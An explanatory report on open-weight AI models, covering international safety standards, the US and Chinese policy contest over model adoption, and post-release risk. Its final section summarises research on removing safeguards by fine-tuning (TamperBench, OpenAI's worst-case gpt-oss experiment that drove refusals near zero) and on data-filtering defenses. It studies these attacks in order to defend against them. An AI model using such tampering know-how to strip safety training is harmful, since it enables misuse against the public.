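# Open-weight AI models and shared international safety standards: incident reporting, benchmarks and evaluation after release

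## What are open-weight models, and who is meant to agree on their safety?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer's computers adjust during training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, so a copy fits on a hard disk that a small office could buy, although running the model takes much more expensive hardware. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers can use it only by sending requests.

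Companies in the United States and China publish weights, and each government wants the rest of the world to build on its own country's models. Policy writers call this diffusion, meaning the adoption of a country's AI by firms, governments and people at home and abroad. But a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can do so wherever there is a copy, regardless of who trained it. So some experts and officials want countries to share at least the safety work while they compete for users.

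Open-source AI is a stricter term than open-weight. It means the developer also releases the code and information about the training data. With the weights alone, an outsider can run a model and change it, but cannot look up how it was trained. Many writers ignore the difference and call any downloadable model open-source.

An open-weight model can pass through several companies and countries before it reaches the people who use it. In a hypothetical case, a developer in Beijing posts the weights of a chatbot model on a public download site. A small software firm in Nairobi downloads them for free and trains the model further on twenty thousand old messages between pharmacists and customers, in English and Swahili. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes a tiny fraction of the computing that the original training took. It can add skills or weaken safeguards, which are the training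 and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The firm sells the modified model, called a derivative, under its own brand. It has no data center, so a cloud company in Frankfurt hosts the derivative, running it on its own machines and charging for access. A pharmacy chain in Kampala pays for access and puts the model behind the help button on its website.

If the pharmacy's chatbot advises a customer to double a dose of blood thinner, the pharmacy knows what happened but may never have heard of the developer in Beijing. The developer cannot see the conversation and has no list of who holds copies of the model. Another firm, perhaps in Manila, may be about to build on the same weights and inherit the same flaw.

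An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Under a common incident-reporting protocol, the pharmacy or the host would file a report in a form that authorities in other countries could also use. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which laboratories in different countries could use to compare models. In this case, the tasks might be several hundred dosage questions with answers from pharmacists. Post-deployment evaluation means testing or monitoring a model after its release, which for an open-weight model includes derivatives that the original developer has never seen.

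### A proposal from a workshop in Beijing

In December 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, worked out a proposal along these lines with a group of international experts. They met for two days in Beijing, hosted by Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Center's director, Daniel Castro, made the case for the proposal in ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024). He argued that many countries want to lead in AI, but "they do not need to compete on developing the foundations for AI safety". He thought open models, which he loosely calls open-source, were a good place to cooperate because they are already public.

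That argument works well for access to the models, but less well for the tests. A government needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model, whereas laboratories in Washington and Beijing can test the same open-weight file without asking anybody. The tests are harder to share because a set of questions that measures whether a model can help build a chemical weapon is itself risky to pass around, and developers can train on any questions that testers publish. Rivals with access to the same model may therefore be unwilling to show each other how they tested it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for as much transparency as possible about evaluations, except for sensitive material of this kind, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

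The workshop's statement, published by the Center for Data Innovation, lists eighteen priorities. The experts proposed "consistent protocols for AI safety incident reporting" across countries and institutions, and suggested incentives for those who report. They wanted methods for testing open models that people can trust "even between countries with strained relationships". They also wanted clarity about who writes the standards for open models, since both the formal standards organizations and the new government AI safety institutes had a claim to that role. None of the priorities is specifically about post-deployment evaluation, though an outsider who downloads and tests a public model is already doing a simple version of it.

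Other entries concern who gets to take part. The experts wanted countries without an AI safety institute to have a place in the global forums, and conferences to be held in cities that researchers from every region can get visas to visit. They also wanted clarity about what different countries mean by "safety" and "security", which Chinese covers with one word, *anquan*. Any lasting safety process, they said, "should not be owned by any one country". They wanted researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

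The statement sets priorities but no mechanism for carrying them out. It provides no office to receive incident reports, no threshold for what counts as an incident, no list of tests, no deadline and no budget. On who should write standards, the experts proposed only to "advance discussions". They are anonymous because the workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who was there. The Center adds that participants "may not agree with some or all parts of the statement", and no government signed it. It would therefore be wrong to cite the workshop as a case of American and Chinese agreement. The statement is better read as a list of jobs that somebody would have to do, and on the American side the obvious candidate is a small office in the Commerce Department.

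### The U.S. center and its three names

The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has had three names in three years. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the department announced in November 2023. That same week, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and ministers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists a few tasks for the institute, including work with "similar institutes in ally and partner nations".

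In May 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and coordination around it. Raimondo did not present the institute as neutral. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce release, she wanted the rules for AI "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

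On June 3, 2025, her successor under President Trump, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It is unclear which standards he meant. Companies had shared details of their models with the institute voluntarily, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

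The center's latest name followed a change in official vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. By the next day, NIST had put the new term on its existing AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By October 12, the press was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for instance in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

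The center's stated tasks hardly changed with that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, almost word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and the agency's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". The 2023 founding announcement differs more from Lutnick's announcement and everything since.

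| Subject | First mandate (November 2023) | Present mandate (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Develop guidelines to measure and improve security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; give researchers places to test for emerging risks | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
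| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess adversary systems and the adoption of foreign ones; look for backdoors and malign foreign influence |
| Other governments | Align and coordinate work with the institutes of allies and partners | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad; ensure U.S. dominance of international standards |

Commentators disagreed about how much the 2025 change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

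MacKenzie has a point about the testing. In November 2024, AISI was already leading a taskforce with the Defense and Energy Departments and others on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Rivalry was part of that work too, since the taskforce was meant to help "maintain American leadership in AI development", according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. But Carvao's reading fits the documents better on dealings with other governments. The founders' task of coordinating with partner institutes is no longer on the list, and the center now has instructions to resist foreign rules and win the contest over standards.

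The center's present mandate includes tasks on adversary systems and foreign adoption, which give it a reason to test Chinese open-weight models that the rest of the world is downloading. NIST lists 2026 assessments of two of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Other countries can use such results, but none of the mandate's six tasks is about exchanging incident reports with foreign governments. The center is also under orders to secure American dominance, so it will have trouble persuading officials in Beijing, or perhaps in Nairobi, that its findings are disinterested. It has only about $10 million a year, according to ABC News.

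### The Network

The center does much of its work with other governments through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Raimondo announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement on which the network is based and were possible members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In September, however, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya.

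The Commerce and State Departments opened the first meeting in San Francisco on November 20, 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. They had already run a first joint test on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B.

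The members' mission statement describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise", and it has no powers beyond that. In San Francisco, the members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. NIST's account of the meeting includes no commitment about what a government should do when an assessment produces bad results.

In December 2025 the members met again, in San Diego, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed the new name to the members' long-term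 priorities and the pace of AI development, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked mostly about trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states more bluntly that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". On the same page NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although CAISI did not get that name until seven months later.

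Under its new name, the Network (NAAIMES) has concentrated on how to test models. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July and is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It recommends scoring every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out the most each can do. Using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's full abilities is called elicitation. The guidance does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. Both matter a good deal for open-weight models, because users can try to remove the safeguards for as long as they like.

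So benchmarks have a home in the Network. Incident reporting is not among its four founding areas, unless one reads it into "information sharing".

China has never belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" from the list of founding members, since it had attended the Bletchley Park summit a year earlier. In July 2026, UK AISI still listed only the ten founding members. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, because anyone can download them. But downloading a model doesn't give members reports of what has gone wrong with it inside China, or give Chinese regulators a reason to accept the test results or share warnings in return.

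A separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it on July 16, 2026, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. WAICO's aims include global governance that keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair". That summer, the United Nations also convened all 193 of its member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). The United States and China both have seats in the dialogue, but it is a meeting of governments about policy and has no laboratory to run tests.

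## What do countries gain when others adopt their open models?

A developer that posts its weights for free earns nothing from the download itself. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the commission that advises the U.S. Congress on economic and security relations with China, argues that the developer's country still gains from what people do with the model afterwards. The paper is about China, but most of its reasoning would hold for any country whose models other people build on.

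### From a free download to influence

The first gain comes from derivatives. A company that wants a model for captioning videos can start from somebody else's weights and pay only for the fine-tuning. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, did this with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and in late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. By March 2026 Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives there, according to Luong. The original developers can study and borrow from this work, which gives them some research for free. Adoption also makes them better known. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab founded in 2021 that publishes its models, raised $619 million when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

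Price is a major reason to adopt open models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 had the same score on an index of benchmark results but cost $4.81.

Popular models also attract work from the companies that run them. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters take part in producing each token. One Qwen flagship, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters. A host has to adapt its software to designs like this before it can run them cheaply, and it has reason to start with the models its customers ask for. Chip makers have the same incentive. Chinese AI companies are adopting more Chinese hardware, according to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*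 (2026). This gives China an extra stake in the popularity of its models, because a popular model that runs well on a Chinese chip helps promote the chip.

Whoever trains a model decides what it refuses to discuss, which languages it handles well and how it formats requests to other programs. When a developer shares neither data nor code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream", as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts it. About 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads, so a few labs make these decisions for many products. Luong warns that some Chinese models censor political topics, and that the United States could lose its ability to set technical standards and norms for AI.

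Finally, switching models takes work. Suppose the software firm in Nairobi, which fine-tuned a Chinese chatbot model for pharmacies, wants to move to an American one. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning on its twenty thousand messages, rewrite its prompts, rerun the dosage questions and explain to the pharmacy chain why the chatbot now sounds different. Staying is easier if the Chinese developer's next version uses the same formats as the last. People in Washington who favor a harder line on China fear that Beijing is using such models to make American companies dependent on them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

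### Where the chain is weak

Anyone can copy the weights, which weakens this argument. When a cloud company in Frankfurt hosts a Chinese model, the company keeps the fees and the customers' conversations. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, but says its Chinese models run "only through approved US-based service providers". So Alibaba doesn't see what Airbnb's customers type, and US-based providers get the hosting business.

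This matters for the second of Luong's two loops, in which companies use models, collect data from that use and improve the models with it. The paper's example is a factory in Guangdong that used data from high-definition cameras to improve its quality inspection, cut equipment repairs by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. That factory and its data are in China. If a factory in Brazil runs a copy of the same model, the data stay in Brazil unless the owner chooses to share them. So the second loop is a poor argument for giving AI away abroad, though a decent one for spreading it at home. Even at home the loop has problems. In 2025 Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

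The country of origin can withhold the next version of a model, which gives it some leverage, but it can't stop adopters from using the version they already have.

How hard it is to switch models depends on how people use them. Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many models, were not locked in to any one of them, and their usage shifted within months. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Meta's share of tokens among leading open models on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share fell from as much as 75.6 percent in June to 31.1 percent the next January. By then, a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released in December already had 27.2 percent.

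OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is for most firms, because it is a marketplace built to offer many models in one place. Its figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta's "zero" may be a small number that fell outside the top ten. Firms that have fine-tuned a model seem to switch more slowly. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10 percent of new derivatives through early 2026, although few new versions had come out in the previous year. This suggests that people who build on a model are mildly loyal to it, while people who rent one have almost no loyalty.

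### Counting adoption

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful count, using Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its main comparisons include only downloads of models less than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1 percent of downloads and American models 15.8 percent, the first time China had led.

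More than half of those downloads were credited to neither country. Models posted by unaffiliated users made up 33.8 percent, and those posted by international or online groups made up 23.8 percent. Some of these groups mainly repackage other people's work, for example by compressing a model to fit on a laptop. Three such groups together accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. A compressed copy of Qwen or Llama counts toward the group that posted it, so China's 1.3-point lead is much smaller than the share that might belong to either country.

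Other counts give China a much bigger lead. The Decoder, a technology news site, published a table from the same project that puts China at 44.2 percent and the United States at 27.9 percent for 2025. That table lists 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion worldwide over five years. The two counts must follow different rules, and the most likely difference is that the table includes repeat downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked only about 1,500 prominent language models and sorted them by the location of the developer's headquarters, which leaves out hobbyists and most repackagers. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

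| What is counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: downloads of models under a year old, one per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder: downloads of models in their first year | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand: downloads of prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| Lambert and Brand: new derivatives of those models | February 2026 | 70% | 26% |

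Hugging Face (2026) gives another figure for China, 41 percent of the past year's downloads. Any single percentage for China's share depends mostly on what the count excludes.

Download counts may have little to do with use. A student's test script that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year to a raw count, while a host that fetches a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. Small models therefore dominate, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Hugging Face's numbers also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. These tallies sort models by country of origin and don't record where the downloader is. An engineer in Hangzhou who fetches Qwen counts the same as one in Nairobi, so the totals alone cannot show how far a country's models have spread abroad.

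Measures other than download counts mostly also put Chinese models ahead. On OpenRouter, Chinese models accounted for 72.7 percent of the tokens of leading open models in January 2026. In October, the three most popular models of any kind there were Chinese, according to AsiaOne. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44 percent of the 2026 research papers that relied on a single family of models used an open-weight family. Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of that use, or roughly a quarter of all the single-family papers.

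The evidence on start-ups is much thinner. Luong cites a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. Investors mainly see companies seeking funding, and one person's impression of those companies is a weak basis for a national figure. There is firmer evidence for individual companies. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks.

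China leads in open models, though nobody has measured the size of its lead well. Open models are also a smaller part of the market than closed models, and the leading closed models are American. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue.

### What Washington wants

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It calls for leading American open models "founded on American values" but leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. It also proposes making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

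The same day, President Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to set up an AI export program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centers, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. Such a package can lock buyers in, which free weights mostly don't, because a data center is much harder to replace than a file. But it doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use the American model, since a ministry that has bought American chips can download Qwen and run it on them.

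American open models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Some have done very well for their size. Lambert and Brand found that six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. But by March 2026, Nvidia, IBM and the other newer American entrants had about 56 million downloads combined, while Qwen had 942 million.

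The administration has also tried to make Chinese models less attractive. It accuses Chinese labs of distillation, in this case training their own models on the output of American ones. The State Department has been raising the accusation with other governments. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property this way could face sanctions, though none had as of late November.

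A milder idea that surfaced that month would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's report. The hope is to embarrass companies out of using the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

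Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China and is already investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, welcomed it. He argued that Chinese models pose risks even when a company runs them on its own machines. He has a point, since every copy of a model contains any flaw in its weights, and U.S. tests have found DeepSeek's models more exposed to cyber risks than comparable American ones. But the risk that customers' data end up in China depends on who hosts the model, and a notice stating only "we use Qwen" would not identify the host.

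It is also hard to say when a derivative stops being Chinese. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained". A workable rule would have to make clear whether that model and Composer 2 still count as Chinese. The government might have to post a notice of its own, because one of its websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

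Notices of this kind would be useful in safety work, whatever officials intend. If the notices named the version, someone who found a dangerous flaw in Qwen could see which companies to warn, though the notices would not help with a flaw in Nemotron.

### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government has backed open development since its 2017 AI plan. It reaffirmed this in its 2021 five-year plan and in the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which sets targets for using AI across the economy. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested in open-source AI, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, according to data Luong cites from the research group Epoch AI. The American total was still higher, at 622, but had grown less than threefold.

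The other explanation is a shortage of chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese labs have less computing power. In 2025 the American company xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Labs with few chips save a good deal by building on finished models instead of starting from scratch. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the further training that turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. That figure excludes the much larger cost of V3 itself. Publishing weights also lets a Chinese lab reach foreign users without having enough chips to serve them all, because foreign hosts run the models on their own chips.

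Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to necessity. If China favors open models because of a shortage, its policy could change when the shortage ends, which would matter to everyone who builds on Chinese models.

On October 16, 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Exports of 14 would be illegal, and the other 26 would face restrictions but could still go abroad "in a compliant manner", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The journalist Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, sets out how the draft treats large models. Those trained on China's "core data" could not leave at all. The core technology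 of other models would fall under restrictions if it met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and over the internet. The restrictions apply to transferring ownership or licenses abroad and to installing an unpublished model on machines overseas. Rong traces the restrictions partly to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose makers moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell the company to Meta. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale.

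The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is under the limit, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and its ranking would still bring it under the draft, but it is exempt because DeepSeek has published the full weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the limit and is closed, so the exemption does not cover it. The draft therefore favors companies that publish, at least for models already released.

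China's proposed export controls could still affect new models. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final list keeps this arrangement, a lab with a new model above one of the thresholds might still have to ask the government before posting the weights. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), and it may approve such releases as a matter of course. But it would be able to hold them back, so the firm in Nairobi would keep the weights it has but might not get the next version.

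## What can be tested and repaired once a model's weights are public?

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but nobody could have reliably stopped people from using and sharing their copies, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

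The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, and put filters around the model that block dangerous questions and answers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish filters with the weights, but these are separate programs that anyone running the model can leave off. If the developer posts a corrected version, it cannot force holders of the old one to switch. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes such options as "lost permanently" on release.

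Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it without the developer's consent. They can also inspect the weights and change them to see what happens. The developer can't secretly give testers a better-behaved version. UK AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without going through Z.ai's service, and DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available at the time. If two laboratories get different results, a third can rerun both tests on identical weights, even years later.

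The developer's permission still matters a little once weights are public. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open models have terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing, and that these developers don't consistently promise testers legal protection.

### Safeguards that users can train away

Chatbots usually learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after they have learned the information needed to answer them. Refusal training leaves that information in the weights, and more training can undo the refusals. Papers that propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best last only several hundred training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a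 batch of examples, so 300 steps of 16 examples each is 4,800 examples. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from reporting results in different units.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had published defenses added. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched 40 settings for the most damaging one. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that answers harmful requests but has lost the relevant knowledge poses little threat.

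All 21 models ended up with worst-case scores above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did no better in a smaller trial. No defense withstood the attacks at full strength. Some helped against a deliberately weak attack, and on one model a tuned defense cut the score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

In two of the nine kinds of tampering, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless data, as the firm in Nairobi did with its pharmacy messages, and the models still became more willing to help with harmful requests. The firm may therefore have unintentionally weakened its chatbot's safeguards, and it wouldn't know unless it tested whether the chatbot refused harmful requests as well as whether it gave correct dosages.

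### The worst case for gpt-oss

Losing the refusals matters most if the model could help someone do serious harm. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training system.

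One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell close to 0 percent, and it kept its general abilities. In other rounds, the team tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges that require breaking into a system.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It was good at written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3.

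The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking barely improved on the original. No model completed an attack in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the challenges set for professionals.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the experiment was a hard test by the standards of such research, because few attackers could have used a training system as good as OpenAI's. However, the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, so a patient attacker might get further.

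Other developers have reported much less. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open models from 2025, one per developer, and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its derivatives. Developers may have done some of this without documenting it, but a foreign government couldn't tell from the documentation.

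### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising defense is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of the text. For the others, the team removed documents about biology with possible uses in weapons. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, and more than 90 percent of the text passed without being flagged. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, including many about harmless biology. A less strict one used a small trained classifier to let some of these documents back in during the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

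The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had, and the models showed no loss of ability in other subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a different safeguard that had been added after training.

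The evidence has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or around $100 at $3 per chip-hour, so a serious attacker could afford to go much further. The team also measured knowledge with exam questions on related but harmless facts, not with tasks resembling weapon-making. They did handle the multiple-choice exam carefully. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

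Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard helped with this, but nothing the team tried held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the documents could also read them without the model, so the model's help may be modest. How much this weakness matters depends on whether a model that lacks knowledge of the subject is as bad as a novice at finding and using the right papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

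It is unclear how well filtering works in the biggest models. OpenAI removed hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no real difference in biology scores. This is weak evidence against filtering, because halving the datasets still left many biology papers in the training data.

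Data filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that dual-use information is difficult to filter but concludes that filtering "remains a safer option" as long as safeguards added after training are so fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available and recommends combining it with others.

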